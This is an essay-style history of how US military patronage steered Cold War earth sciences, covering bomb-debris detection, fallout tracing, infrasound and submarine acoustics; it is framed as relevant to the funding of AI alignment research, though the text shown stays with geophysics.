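# How military funding shaped Cold War geophysics, and what it implies for AI alignment research

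## Earth science before the Cold War, and the ways a patron can steer research

Geophysics is the study of the Earth by physical measurement. Its branches include seismology (earthquakes and the waves they send out), physical oceanography (the temperature, salinity and movement of the sea) and meteorology (the weather and the atmosphere). All three were small fields in the United States in 1940. They grew enormously during the Cold War, and the American armed forces paid for most of the growth because they wanted to find enemy submarines and hide their own, aim missiles, and detect nuclear tests.

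Historians have argued since the 1980s over how military money changed the sciences, beyond making them larger. A similar question now arises about AI alignment research because companies that build the most capable AI models pay for much of it. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and to check that they do.

Here, a patron is whoever pays for research and can decide whether it continues. Steering is a patron's effect on which questions, methods, instruments and data a science takes up. It does not include falsifying results, which plays little part in this history. Most of the evidence is American.

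### Three sciences around 1940

American oceanography was tiny before the Second World War. Naomi Oreskes (2021) writes in the *Introduction* to *Science on a Mission*, her history of Navy funding in the field, that no American then earned a living by studying the ocean beyond coastal waters. The field consisted of two institutions, the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, with a scientific staff of eleven, and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts, which had no year-round staff. Columbus Iselin, who later directed Woods Hole, spent his first winter there alone in the building with the janitor, according to the MBLWHOI Library's account of his career. Scripps launched its first expedition in 1940, to the Gulf of California, on a $10,000 grant from the Geological Society of America, and its director begged the scientists not to stay out a day longer than planned.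 The leaders in the subject were Norwegian, British and German, according to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, a review of Oreskes's book in Issues in Science and Technology.

The little money available came largely from foundations. The Rockefeller Archive Center's *A Broad and Interdisciplinary Field* puts the Rockefeller Foundation's 1930 grant to Woods Hole at $2.5 million, made up of $1 million for the building, $1 million for the endowment and $50,000 a year for ten years. That is hard to reconcile with Oreskes's remark that Woods Hole had no regular external funding, and on these figures her description of a poor science fits Scripps better. Still, foundation funding came late. The National Research Council formed a committee on oceanography in 1919 but disbanded it in 1923 for lack of funds, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Archives* (2004).

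Patrons were already steering oceanography before the Cold War. In 1925 Wickliffe Rose, who ran two of the Rockefeller education boards, toured the American marine laboratories. Federal fisheries officials and T. Wayland Vaughan, the director of Scripps, both complained to him that the money went to research on fish. Vaughan told him that researchers picked up facts about currents and temperatures only "as an incident to studies of special fisheries problems", and that nobody had a plan for a thorough study of any stretch of sea off the American coast. Physical oceanography was a neglected question, which in this history means one that researchers had raised or could have studied but that got little money, equipment or data. The Navy would later favour physical oceanography and leave marine biology short of support.

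Seismology had more equipment and more practical uses. An unsigned survey of the year, reposted online as *1940* (2013), counted 115 seismograph stations in the United States and its territories. Of these, 55 recorded strong ground motion close to an earthquake, which engineers needed to design buildings, bridges and dams. Another 18 recorded lighter local shocks, and five monitored volcanoes in Hawaii. Only 37, under a third, recorded the distant earthquakes that seismologists use to study the Earth's deep interior.

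Goodstein et al. (1985) describe seismology at the California Institute of Technology as an arranged marriage between an American concern with local earthquakes and a European tradition, which Beno Gutenberg brought from Göttingen, of using earthquake records to work out what the planet is made of. The European tradition had done very well. By 1939 Harold Jeffreys in England, and Gutenberg and Charles Richter in California, had each published tables of how long seismic waves take to cross the Earth, and the two sets largely agreed. They implied a solid mantle about 2,900 kilometres thick around a liquid core. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969), a review of the field, names two questions central to all this work: what causes earthquakes, and how wave theory and the structure of the Earth together explain the records.

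American seismologists had a variety of patrons. The Jesuit order ran a network of stations at a time when neither government nor universities gave much support. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a private foundation, took up earthquake research in California, where the seismologist H. O. Wood had listed the stations and equipment needed for a thorough survey, according to Carnegie Science's *Shaking Things Up*. The federal Coast and Geodetic Survey gathered records and eyewitness reports. Oil companies paid for a separate branch of seismology, in which crews set off small explosions and timed the echoes from buried rock. In 1935 the geophysicist Maurice Ewing adapted these methods to study the deep crust under the edge of the Atlantic. He found no trace of the sunken continent that conventional wisdom placed there, and neither he nor the geologist he consulted could explain the result.

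Meteorology was mostly a government service. The Weather Bureau began in the War Department in 1870, moved to Agriculture in the 1890s and went to Commerce in 1940, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The National Weather Service in the 1940s*. These moves give a fair idea of who wanted forecasts. The bureau's early forecasters worked mainly from observations at ground level, according to NOAA, the agency that now contains the weather service. Pilots needed more because they had found that conditions aloft could differ sharply from those on the ground, and T2M's *Weather Workers* connects their needs with a turn towards the physics of the upper air. By 1940 the country had some 34 stations for sounding the upper air, a world record according to *1940 meteorology* (2013), another reposted survey of the year. The survey, which is boosterish in tone, also reports a new university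 department and a new institute. Two years later the Weather Bureau was appealing to women to apply because of an "acute shortage" of trained meteorologists, as the National Weather Service's *On the Front Lines of Change* shows.

### Why weapons made the environment a military subject

Armies and navies had always used maps, tide tables and forecasts. In 1940 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Coast and Geodetic Survey*, the Survey's annual report, was already justifying the agency's work as vital to commerce and "to the national defense". Then the space in which wars took place changed. Oreskes observes that earlier battles had happened on the surface of land or sea, and that even the German U-boats stayed close under it. The new weapons went up through the atmosphere or down into deep water.

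Doel (2024), in *Cold War and Earth Sciences*, attributes the boom mainly to the military's need for knowledge of the natural environment, which officials came to see as the space their weapons would have to cross. The three most important American weapons systems of the early Cold War were long-range aircraft, guided missiles and submarines. Bomber crews needed to know the winds and weather over places where the United States had no observers. Missile guidance depends on the exact distance between launch site and target, and on small variations in gravity along the way. Navies find submarines mainly by sound, but layers of warm and cold water bend it, so a submarine in the right place can go unheard.

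Overseas bases gave the military another reason to learn about the Earth. The United States had 14 before the war and more than 1,000 by 1960, according to a book review in The Spectator, which also recalls that American troops landed in North Africa in the winter of 1942 with hot-weather gear and half froze in the mud. After 1945, the bomb added the need to find nuclear fuel and detect distant tests, according to Distillations' *A Vulnerable Earth*.

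The military favoured the physical environmental sciences. Doel finds that its interest in the biological ones was narrow and occasional, as with whale migration, which mattered because sonar operators could mistake whales for hostile submarines. Military demand also left parts of geophysics largely unchanged. Oil prospecting continued to use the approaches that the industry had developed in the 1920s and 1930s, even though governments regarded oil as strategic. So a discovery made during the Cold War did not necessarily result from it.

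### Waves, yields, basic research and secrecy

An earthquake or an underground explosion sends out several kinds of wave. P-waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel, as sound does in air. They are the fastest, so a seismograph records them first. S-waves arrive later and shake the rock from side to side. Both pass through the body of the Earth, while surface waves travel around the outside. The National Research Council attributes S-waves mostly to the shearing and tearing motion of earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so in principle it should produce a different mixture of waves. Detection means noticing that an event has occurred. Identification means telling an explosion from an earthquake, and is usually harder.

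Magnitude measures the size of an event from its waves. Richter introduced it in 1935 for Californian earthquakes recorded on one type of instrument, the Wood-Anderson seismometer. In its original form

M = log₁₀ A − log₁₀ A₀

where A is the largest swing on the record and A₀ is the swing that a reference earthquake of magnitude zero would produce at the same distance. One step up the scale therefore means ten times the swing. Seismologists later devised versions for other instruments and other waves, so one event can have several magnitudes.

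Yield is the energy of a nuclear explosion, expressed in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. Seismographs don't measure yield directly, so an analyst has to calculate it from the seismic magnitude, using a formula whose constants depend on the rock around the bomb and the rock the waves cross. Even for ordinary earthquakes, the National Research Council in 1969 called efforts to connect magnitude with energy "somewhat faltering".

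Basic research aims at understanding, and applied research at solving a practical problem. Calling research basic doesn't settle whether a patron steered it, because the term describes the researcher's aim and the patron may have a different one. A study of ocean temperature could be basic research for the oceanographer who carried it out and preparation for submarine warfare for the admiral who paid for it. After the war the Office of Naval Research, the Navy's agency for funding science, had a reputation for supporting pure research, and a writer in *Fortune* in 1948 praised it for doing so "with no strings attached". Oreskes finds this peculiar. The office had a legal duty to serve the Navy's mission, so officials who ignored whether research was relevant to that mission would have been failing to do their jobs.

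Classification legally restricts who may see data or results. A scientist who wanted classified ocean data needed a security clearance, which only US citizens could get, and a "need to know". Seismologists, by contrast, had a long tradition of freely exchanging bulletins and records between stations, according to the National Research Council.

### Six channels of influence

In *Science on a Mission*, a review of Oreskes's book of the same title, the philosophers of science Watkins and Ohnesorge use her case studies to identify six ways a patron can steer a science without telling anyone what to conclude.

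- Which questions scientists pursue: the Navy gave priority to underwater sound and salvage, and research on marine life went short.
- How they conceive the thing they study: trouble with sonar drew attention to the thermocline, the layer where the sea's temperature changes quickly with depth, which nearly everyone had ignored.
- Who may see the data: oceanographers who had mapped the sea floor blurred their secret measurements before showing them to colleagues without clearance.
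- Which instruments engineers build: the Navy paid for the deep-diving submersible *Alvin* with undersea warfare and rescue in mind, and scientists took it up for basic research only afterwards.
- Which policies scientists advocate: a senior administrator at Woods Hole campaigned for burying nuclear waste in the seabed, a policy that would have kept his research programme in funds.
- How scientists later describe their motives: oceanographers recalled as pure curiosity work that had in fact served military ends.

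Watkins and Ohnesorge call the list preliminary, and it rests on one historian's account of one field. The cases also differ. The Department of Energy, not the Navy, paid for the work on seabed waste after the researcher's earlier funding ended, so that case is partly about how a scientist responds to losing a patron. In the thermocline case, steering helped. Oreskes credits the Navy's practical problem with leading to an important theory of deep-ocean circulation, and she concludes overall that the patronage both enabled and constricted the science.

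The last channel complicates the evidence on all the others. In 2000 the Office of Naval Research commissioned interviews with oceanographers and geophysicists it had supported, and most praised it, largely for backing basic research. But if decades of dependence change how scientists remember their own reasons, as Watkins and Ohnesorge take Oreskes to have shown, such interviews cannot establish whether the patron interfered with their work. To find out, a historian has to consult proposals, budgets and letters from the time.

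### The missing comparison

Even if the letters show that the Navy turned down a project, the project might not have gone ahead under another patron. To say that a patron steered a field is to say that the field would have looked different under another patron, or none, and nobody can observe that counterfactual. Writing about secret sea-floor data, Oreskes concedes that one cannot prove an advance would have occurred without the secrecy, but she still argues that secrecy held science back. The historian Daniel Kevles, disputing Paul Forman's claim that military money had changed the character of physics, saw little sense in arguing over what scientists might have done in a different world.

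The National Research Council's review attributes the growth of seismology after the war to a general expansion of research, the search for oil, the International Geophysical Year (a worldwide programme of measurement in 1957 and 1958) and Vela Uniform, a Pentagon programme on detecting underground tests. Only the last was a military seismology programme, and a graph of spending alone can't separate its effect from the others. A field can also overlook questions out of habit, without its patron's influence. Hamblin (2014) asks whether oceanographers' own instruments made it hard for them to see the sea in other ways, and whether their tradition was more descriptive than they supposed.

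According to Doel, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis holds that military money could not have distorted seismology because the field had always been applied, tied to oil and earthquake prediction. The count of American stations in 1940 gives him some support, but Jeffreys and Gutenberg's work on the Earth's core does not, since it was not aimed at finding oil. Still, there seems to have been no unsteered science before the war for the military to divert.

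The answer also depends on which patron we imagine replacing the military. With no patron at all, Scripps would have kept struggling to raise $10,000 for an expedition, and there would have been little deep-sea science to steer. If the fisheries interests had been in charge, currents would probably have stayed neglected. A civilian agency with the Navy's budget might have paid for both physics and biology, but Congress did not create the National Science Foundation until 1950.

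## Tracking bomb debris and the growth of atmospheric science, 1945 to 1963

The military funded atmospheric science partly because it needed to detect Soviet bomb tests. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, who had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked whether anyone was watching for such a test, and nobody was. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* reports that James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, at first refused to believe this ("Hell! We must be doing it!"). That September General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the air force.

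An atomic explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris, may shake the ground, and sends a pressure wave through the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory, trusted only the ground waves. He called the plan to catch debris a thousand miles away "nonsense" because he expected the particles to be too few and too small. In March 1948, Frederick Henriques, chief scientist of a small instrument company called Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporised bomb would condense into grains large enough for a filter to hold. That spring the U.S. Air Force tried all the long-range detection methods at the American tests in the Pacific, as recorded in its *Report of Operation FITZWILLIAM*. The tests showed that Henriques was right about the grains, while the seismic and acoustic results were disappointing.

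### Filters and the date of the explosion

By 1949 weather planes were flying regular routes downwind of the Soviet Union with sheets of filter paper in scoops on the outside. The crews didn't know what the paper was for, only that every three hours someone would depressurise the plane and put in a fresh sheet. Doyle Northrup, who had been technical director of the Air Force's detection office, and Rock described this in a secret account in the CIA's journal in 1966. After landing, technicians counted the radioactive decays from each sheet, and a count above 50 a minute raised an alert.

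Burr (2009), in a guide to the declassified documents, reports 111 alerts before 3 September 1949, all from natural causes. On that day a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back two radioactive filter papers, one measuring 85 counts a minute and the other 153. Over the next two weeks, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts.

Chemists at Tracerlab dissolved the papers and separated the elements. A fission bomb creates many radioactive isotopes at the same instant, in proportions that the Americans knew from their own tests, and each isotope then decays at its own rate. The ratio between two of them therefore works as a clock:

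t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁ − λ₂)

Here t is the time since the explosion, R₀ is the ratio of the two isotopes' activities at the start, R is the ratio now, and λ₁ and λ₂ are their decay rates. Barium-140 has a half-life of about 13 days and cerium-144 has one of about 285 days, so the ratio of barium to cerium halves roughly every 13 days. If several pairs of isotopes give the same date, the isotopes formed together in an explosion. A reactor produces them over months, so different pairs give different dates.

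Invention & Technology reports that Tracerlab dated the explosion to midnight, Greenwich time, at the start of 29 August, which was an hour too early. The Air Force's official report more cautiously gave a range of 27 to 30 August, according to Burr. The mixture of plutonium and uranium in the debris suggested a plutonium bomb with a uranium shell, much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The Navy had a cheaper method. Its physicists noticed that their radiation counters rose whenever it rained, so they collected rainwater from clean aluminium roofs in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and added aluminium sulphate to make the radioactive particles settle. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*, recall asking for $80,000 for a network of such stations while the Air Force wanted $32 million for its flights. The Kodiak samples were far more radioactive than the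 Air Force filter paper that the Navy's chemists received. Secrecy hampered even the programme's own scientists. When Lockhart and Blifford wrote up an early trial of the method, the Navy classified their report Top Secret and for a while would not let them read it.

### Tracing the wind backwards

The Air Force had a date for the explosion but still needed a location, so it turned to the Special Projects Section, a handful of security-cleared meteorologists at the Weather Bureau whom other agencies could hire. They started from the stretch of flight on which the plane had picked up the debris and traced the debris back by hand, using wind measurements from balloons that weather stations released twice a day.

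The method, which Stein, Draxler and colleagues (2015), in *NOAA's HYSPLIT Atmospheric Transport and Dispersion Modeling System*, describe, follows the surface in the atmosphere where the pressure is 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This surface lies near 18,000 feet, where the plane had been flying. The meteorologists assumed that the wind there was geostrophic, which means that it blows along the contours of the pressure surface at a speed set by the slope of the surface and the rotation of the Earth:

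V = (g / f) × slope

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f depends on latitude. From the wind on one chart they moved the air back a few hours, read the wind at the new position from an earlier chart, and repeated the step until the line reached the date of the explosion. They drew six such lines, from different parts of the flight.

Their estimate of the site was off by only about 5% of the distance the air had travelled. NOAA (2024) gives 20% as the typical error, so they were probably lucky. Over 5,000 kilometres, those errors would be 250 and 1,000 kilometres. Air also rises and sinks, which a line on a constant-pressure chart cannot show. Stein and colleagues trace their computer model back to the 1949 calculation, and forecasters now use the model for wildfire smoke, desert dust and volcanic ash.

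### Pressure waves and a refused budget

The third method depends on infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear. Air absorbs low frequencies only weakly, and warm layers high in the atmosphere bend the waves back towards the ground, so the pressure wave from a large explosion can travel thousands of kilometres. A station has several sensitive microphones spread out in a pattern. The wave reaches them at slightly different times, and for two microphones a distance d apart the delay is

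τ = d cos θ / c

where c is the speed of sound and θ the angle between the wave's path and the line joining the microphones. Delays among three or more microphones give the direction, and the directions from two stations cross at the source. The arrival times then show when the explosion happened. Bigger explosions tend to send out longer waves, which gives a rough idea of yield.

In September 1949 analysts searched the acoustic records and found nothing. After the President announced the Soviet test, they searched them again and found weak signals at two stations. According to Northrup and Rock, these signals placed the explosion at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, fixed its time, and gave a yield of about 20 kilotons.

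Acoustic research, meanwhile, had been severely short of money. The military's Research and Development Board controlled the budget, and its atomic energy committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, approved work on debris and on telling explosions from earthquakes but rejected the acoustic work as too unpromising. The board cut a request for $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million. It was approving a further cut during the weeks when the debris samples were coming in, and had to reverse the decision.

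Northrup's account is not neutral, because his office lost that argument. The committee had a reasonable case, since Navy physicists had judged sound unpromising in 1947 and the Pacific trials had gone badly. Still, the episode suggests that "the military" is too simple a name for the patron. Scientific advisers, who guessed wrong in this case, decided which methods the generals could pay for.

### Fallout as a tracer

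Scientists can trace moving air by the bomb debris it carries. Lester Machta, who led the Weather Bureau group, proposed using the debris to study weather systems, according to Physics Today's *Lester Machta*. Lake Tahoe News' *Overlooked weather trackers* (2017) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission, which needed to know where fallout would land, became the group's main client. From 1952, hydrogen bombs made fallout a global problem because they threw debris into the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, where rain cannot wash it out.

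The commission's largest survey, Project Sunshine, began in secret in 1953. It tracked strontium-90, a fission product with a half-life of about 29 years. Strontium behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from soil to grass to milk to bone. Researchers collected soil, food and human bones from many countries, including those of dead infants, often without asking the parents. Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission who had invented radiocarbon dating, told a closed meeting in 1955 that anyone good at "body snatching" would be serving his country.

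In 1957 Laurence Kulp's group at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory reported a worldwide average of 0.12 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium in human bone for late 1955. That was about one ten-thousandth of the limit then applied to workers. The result roughly matched the group's prediction from fallout and diet, which supported their account of how strontium reached people. A worldwide average could not show what happened to children who drank milk in places with heavy fallout.

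Libby held that bomb debris stayed in the stratosphere for five to ten years on average, losing much of its radioactivity, and then came down evenly over the globe. Machta thought that stratospheric air sank mainly in the middle latitudes, especially in late winter and spring, which would bring more fallout to the northern belt where most people live. The two men were not on equal terms. Before giving his public talk *Meteorological Factors Affecting Spread of Radioactivity from Nuclear Bombs* in November 1956, Machta (1956) sent the text to the commission for security review and invited Libby's comments. It is unclear whether Libby changed anything.

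Sampling flights largely settled how long bomb debris stayed in the stratosphere. Balloons, and from 1957 the Pentagon's U-2 aircraft, drew stratospheric air through filters. In October 1958 Weather Bureau meteorologists estimated from these filters that the stratosphere held debris from only about five megatons of fission, though they warned that the filters' efficiency was uncertain. Early in 1959 the Defense Department estimated that half the debris would come down in about two years. By 1962, when Machta and Telegadas (1962) presented *Worldwide Fallout Since 1959* to Congress, the seasons and geography of fallout had become a subject in their own right. Military measurements had thus weakened the Atomic Energy Commission's reassurances, which fits poorly with the view that patrons simply get the answers that suit them.

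The tracer work improved the wind calculations too. Machta followed debris from a Soviet test of 1 September 1961 and found that it reached filters on the ground several days after its predicted arrival at 30,000 feet. By then his group had begun to use isentropic surfaces, which rise and sink with the air, instead of constant-pressure surfaces.

Bombs also created a tracer for carbon. Neutrons from the explosions turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, which ends up in carbon dioxide. It then moves between the air, living things on land and the Earth's other "reservoirs" of carbon, as the radio talk *About science; About fallout* calls them. By 1963 testing had nearly doubled the carbon-14 in the air of the northern hemisphere. Once most tests in the atmosphere stopped, the excess fell by half in about ten years. Radioactive decay would have taken 5,730 years, so the carbon must have gone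 into the sea and plants.

In the simplest case, where air exchanges carbon with one very large reservoir, the excess E declines as

E = E₀ e^(−t/τ)

and τ is the average time a carbon dioxide molecule spends in the air. The real case is less tidy, because the stratosphere kept feeding carbon-14 downwards and plants return what they take up. With corrections for this, the bomb carbon fitted earlier estimates from natural carbon-14, which put the stay in the air before a molecule enters the sea at somewhere near ten years or a little less. That could easily mislead. Molecules also come back out of the sea, and seawater chemistry resists absorbing extra carbon dioxide, so the extra gas from burning coal and oil lasts much longer than any one molecule.

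### Polar warming, Greenland and the Geophysical Year

Climate was a military subject by 1947. Hans Ahlmann, a Swedish glaciologist, had given a public lecture in Los Angeles on rising temperatures in the far north and then met Defense officers, according to Florida State University's *FSU expert available for context on early climate change research* (2022). The shortest route between the United States and the Soviet Union lay over the Arctic. Doel, who uncovered the meeting, notes that most people then thought the warming was natural, and that the briefing treated it as a security problem because it would help Soviet shipping and farming. The military therefore had a reason to want climate measurements even if no one was worried about coal smoke.

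At Camp Century, a nuclear-powered base under the Greenland ice cap, the US Army planned to hide medium-range missiles in tunnels. It also drilled into the ice, because it needed to know how the glacier moved. The drill reached the bottom in 1966, almost 1,400 metres down. The Army never deployed the missiles, but Willi Dansgaard, a Danish physicist it did not employ, saw that the ice core could be used to estimate past temperatures. He measured the core's oxygen isotopes, which vary with the temperature at which the snow formed, and with American colleagues published a climate record reaching back some 100,000 years.

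The International Geophysical Year of 1957 and 1958 mixed motives on a larger scale. Lloyd Berkner, an American physicist and government adviser, helped conceive it at a dinner party in April 1950. Days later he submitted a report to the State Department with a confidential appendix on using scientific contacts abroad to gather intelligence (Goossen, 2020, *A benchmark for the environment*). The United States could not measure the whole planet alone, so the organisers had to attract other countries, including the Soviet Union, and they presented the project as peaceful and universal. Sixty-six of the world's 97 states joined.

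The National Science Foundation's entire budget in 1954 was $8 million, but within four years it had received $43 million for the International Geophysical Year. That figure understates the project's cost, because the armed forces also carried people to Antarctica and other remote places and kept the bases running, at an estimated cost of $200 million to $1 billion (Hough 2008, *Seismology and the International Geophysical Year*). Counting only research grants would leave out this military support and make the project look like a civilian programme.

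Scientists also helped set the agenda, alongside military planners. In 1955, Dutch scientists proposed measuring radioactivity in the air. Scandinavian meteorologists, who had been measuring carbon dioxide since 1952, helped add it to the programme by 1956. Participating countries sent their records to shared data centres. Goossen argues that this research, prompted by security worries, gave later environmentalists much of their evidence.

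### Who paid for the carbon dioxide record

Charles David Keeling's record of carbon dioxide in the air is the most famous product of the Geophysical Year. His first money came from the Air Pollution Foundation, which car and oil companies had set up to study smog, rather than from the military or the government. His research director at the California Institute of Technology applied for it in 1954. The proposal mentioned that burning coal and petroleum might affect the climate, and the foundation approved $13,814, according to DeSmog's *New Evidence Reveals Fossil Fuel Industry Sponsored Climate Science in 1954* (2024). The American Institute of Physics says Keeling himself mostly wanted to understand the geochemistry. A senior colleague helped him get support from a contract with the Atomic Energy Commission, which was curious about isotopes from its own bombs.

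The Weather Bureau then paid Charles David Keeling to start monitoring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and at the South Pole. Roger Revelle, the director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, hired him with a small grant from the International Geophysical Year. The Office of Naval Research had amply supported Revelle's earlier work, according to Spencer Weart's *The Discovery of Global Warming*. Revelle preferred large surveys of air and sea every ten years or so. But according to Scripps, Keeling kept up his contacts with Harry Wexler at the Weather Bureau and got the continuous measurements he wanted. Within a couple of years, he had found that carbon dioxide was increasing steadily, with a seasonal rise and fall as northern plants decay and grow.

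It is hard to credit any one patron with Keeling's discovery that carbon dioxide was rising. The Navy had made Revelle's institution rich enough to house the work, and military transport kept the Antarctic base open. Having several sources of money also let Keeling get round his director's preference. A 1957 report described climate research at the Weather Bureau, its obvious civilian home, as still neglected, and many climate papers of the period acknowledge the Office of Naval Research. Without military money, climate research would probably have grown more slowly, though Keeling might still have found the rise with a good gas analyser and $13,814.

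### Tracer or poison

Doel finds that earth scientists early in the Cold War generally thought fallout's usefulness as a tracer outweighed the concerns of geneticists and marine biologists. Revelle urged colleagues to say "artificial radiation" instead of "fall out". Geneticists such as A. H. Sturtevant and Hermann Muller warned that any added radiation would cause some mutations.

Funding does not fully explain the split between physicists and geneticists over fallout. The commission that tested the bombs paid for much of the tracer work, but it was also a leading patron of American genetics, and geneticists still spoke out. Machta contradicted Libby while his group depended on Libby's agency. The two sides were also calculating different things, and could both be right. Physicists who compared fallout with natural background radiation found a small increase, while geneticists multiplied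 a tiny risk by the population of the world, over generations, and got a large number of people harmed.

A comparison across countries strengthens the case that funding mattered. The Dutch proposal of 1955, by scientists outside the American weapons programme, warned that radioactive air might become "a serious menace to health" but also promised useful meteorology. In Japan, fallout studies led to demands for an end to testing. These researchers had different funders, but Japan had also suffered two atomic bombings and, in 1954, the irradiation of a fishing crew by an American test, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of funding.

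The patron's influence is easier to see in what scientists did not measure. Project Sunshine researchers measured strontium-90 around the world, but during the 1950s hardly anyone measured iodine-131 in milk from farms downwind of the Nevada test site, although it collects in children's thyroid glands. This may be because iodine-131, with a half-life of eight days, was of little use for tracing slow movements of air around the globe, or because the results could have embarrassed the commission at home.

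### Infrasound after 1963

Detecting tests by their pressure waves worked better in the 1950s than Oppenheimer's committee had expected, because the bombs grew larger. The 1958 Geneva conference included acoustic stations among the tools for policing a test ban, and in October 1961 the pressure wave from a Soviet test of about 50 megatons circled the Earth more than once. After the 1963 treaty, American, Soviet and British tests moved underground, where an explosion barely disturbs the air.

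France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, so Invention & Technology is too early in dating the end of airborne detection to the same treaty. But satellites could now detect the flash of a test. The United States shut down its infrasound network in the mid-1970s, and research shrank to a few groups, including teams at Los Alamos, NOAA and the French atomic energy agency, even though volcanoes, storms and meteors still produced infrasound.

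The 1996 test ban revived funding for infrasound research. Its drafters wanted to detect explosions in the air over remote oceans, so they included 60 infrasound stations in a global monitoring system. Governments had to fund research that had languished for twenty years on how to reduce wind noise at the microphones and how winds in the upper atmosphere bend the waves. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, about twenty of the new stations recorded it, and researchers used the signals to estimate its energy.

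## Submarine warfare and the study of the deep ocean, 1944 to 1977

Navies search for submarines with sound because light and radio waves weaken quickly in sea water. Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Passive sonar picks up only the noise that a vessel makes. Either way, the operator has to know where the sound will go, and it rarely travels in a straight line.

### How sea water bends sound

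Sound moves faster in water that is warmer, saltier or under more pressure. A rough formula is

c = 1449 + 4.6T − 0.055T² + 1.3(S − 35) + 0.016z

where c is the speed in metres per second, T the temperature in degrees Celsius, S the salinity in grams of salt per kilogram of water, and z the depth in metres. Salinity varies so little in most of the open ocean that temperature and depth usually matter far more.

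Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly, by the same rule that bends light in glass:

cos θ / c = constant

Here θ is the angle between the sound's path and the horizontal. If the water cools from 20°C to 10°C over a hundred metres of depth, sound that sets out horizontally at the top will be heading downwards at about 11 degrees when it reaches the bottom of that layer, only about a kilometre away.

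Much of the ocean has a layer called the thermocline. It lies between the top 50 to 200 metres, which are generally warm, and the deep water, which is close to freezing, according to American Scientist's *Operational Oceanography* (2022), an excerpt from Oreskes's book. A sonar pulse bends downward as it enters the thermocline, leaving an acoustic shadow that little of the sound reaches.

The acoustic shadow moves as the water warms and cools. In 1937 researchers on the Woods Hole ship *Atlantis* and the destroyer USS *Semmes* studied how a day's sunshine affected the transmission of sound, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Naval Research Reviews* (1966). Submarine crews could use the same knowledge to hide. During the war the biologist William Schevill taught them to use the bathythermograph, an instrument that records temperature against depth, according to his colleague Richard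 Backus in the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Richard Backus Oral History* (2003). After the war a group at Woods Hole worked on lowering the sonar below the layer that interfered with it.

### The deep sound channel and SOSUS

Far below the thermocline the temperature hardly changes, but the pressure keeps rising, so sound speeds up again. Sound is slowest in between, at a depth of about a kilometre, and sound that strays above or below this depth bends back towards it. It can therefore cross an ocean without touching the surface or the bottom, where it would lose energy. It also spreads out mainly sideways, so its intensity falls roughly in proportion to distance instead of distance squared. Between 10 and 1,000 kilometres from the source, it weakens by a factor of about 100 instead of 10,000.

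Maurice Ewing and his colleague J. Lamar Worzel predicted the channel from this reasoning and tested it in the summer of 1944. They listened from the *Saluda* while a second ship dropped four-pound explosive charges up to 900 miles away. The signal built up and then stopped abruptly. Sound that loops far above and below the channel's centre travels further but passes through water where sound moves faster, so it arrives first, while sound that stays near the centre arrives last. In *Glimpses of Oceanography in the Postwar Period* (2008), Munk calls the test the only oceanographic experiment he knows of that unequivocally confirmed an existing theory. He correctly attributes the channel to pressure, not to salinity increasing with depth, as American Scientist's excerpt does.

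Two years later Leonid Brekhovskikh, a Soviet physicist, found the channel by accident. His equipment for another experiment in the Sea of Japan was not ready, so his team used the ship time to set off explosive charges. They found that the sound hardly weakened beyond about 30 nautical miles. Soviet authorities held back his paper until 1948 because the finding had military uses, and he did not learn of Ewing's work until later. The channel would probably have been discovered soon even without Woods Hole, though perhaps not without a navy's involvement.

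The Americans first used the channel for rescue. An airman down at sea could release a small explosive charge, and listening stations would compare when the sound arrived. If it reached one station Δt seconds before another, the airman was cΔt metres closer to the first, where c is the speed of sound in the channel. This put him somewhere on a known curve. A third station gave a second curve, and he was where the two crossed.

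SOSUS, the Sound Surveillance System, applied the idea to finding submarines rather than vessels in need of rescue. The Navy laid hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the sea floor and ran cables from them to stations on shore. A submarine's machinery and propeller make low-pitched noise, which sea water absorbs very little, and some of it enters the channel. Analysts can locate the submarine by comparing when the noise reaches different hydrophones, much as they located bomb tests with microphones.

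Jouvenet explains in *L’océan sous surveillance*, a French review of Oreskes's book, that the regions where sound carried well or badly moved with the seasons and even within a day, so the Navy wanted detailed information that researchers kept up to date. A single survey of the ocean could not provide this, which gave the Navy a reason to support physical oceanography for decades.

The Navy's support came with secrecy. Munk defends the Navy's relations with oceanographers, but he recalls that most of the acoustic discoveries stayed classified for about 15 years. When they were published, the names on the papers had little to do with the people who had done the work. Oceanographers and acoustics specialists meanwhile drifted apart, which he thinks harmed both groups.

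### From the thermocline to a theory of deep currents

Less than a year after the war, Woods Hole signed a contract with the Office of Naval Research to continue its wartime investigations. Officially, this work was called "military defense oceanography", but the staff called it the "basic task". The Navy was especially interested in abyssal circulation, the movement of the deepest water. The standard textbook of 1942 had described currents below 2,000 metres as negligible. German oceanographers thought the cold bottom water came from the polar regions but could not explain how it spread.

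Henry Stommel, who solved much of this problem, had joined Woods Hole in 1944 with a degree in astronomy and some courses at Yale's divinity school. His first job was to analyse temperature profiles from sound-transmission trials. He had moral doubts about war work and considered antisubmarine research "the least immoral" kind available to him, as Oreskes recounts in *Stommel, Henry Melson*, an encyclopedia entry.

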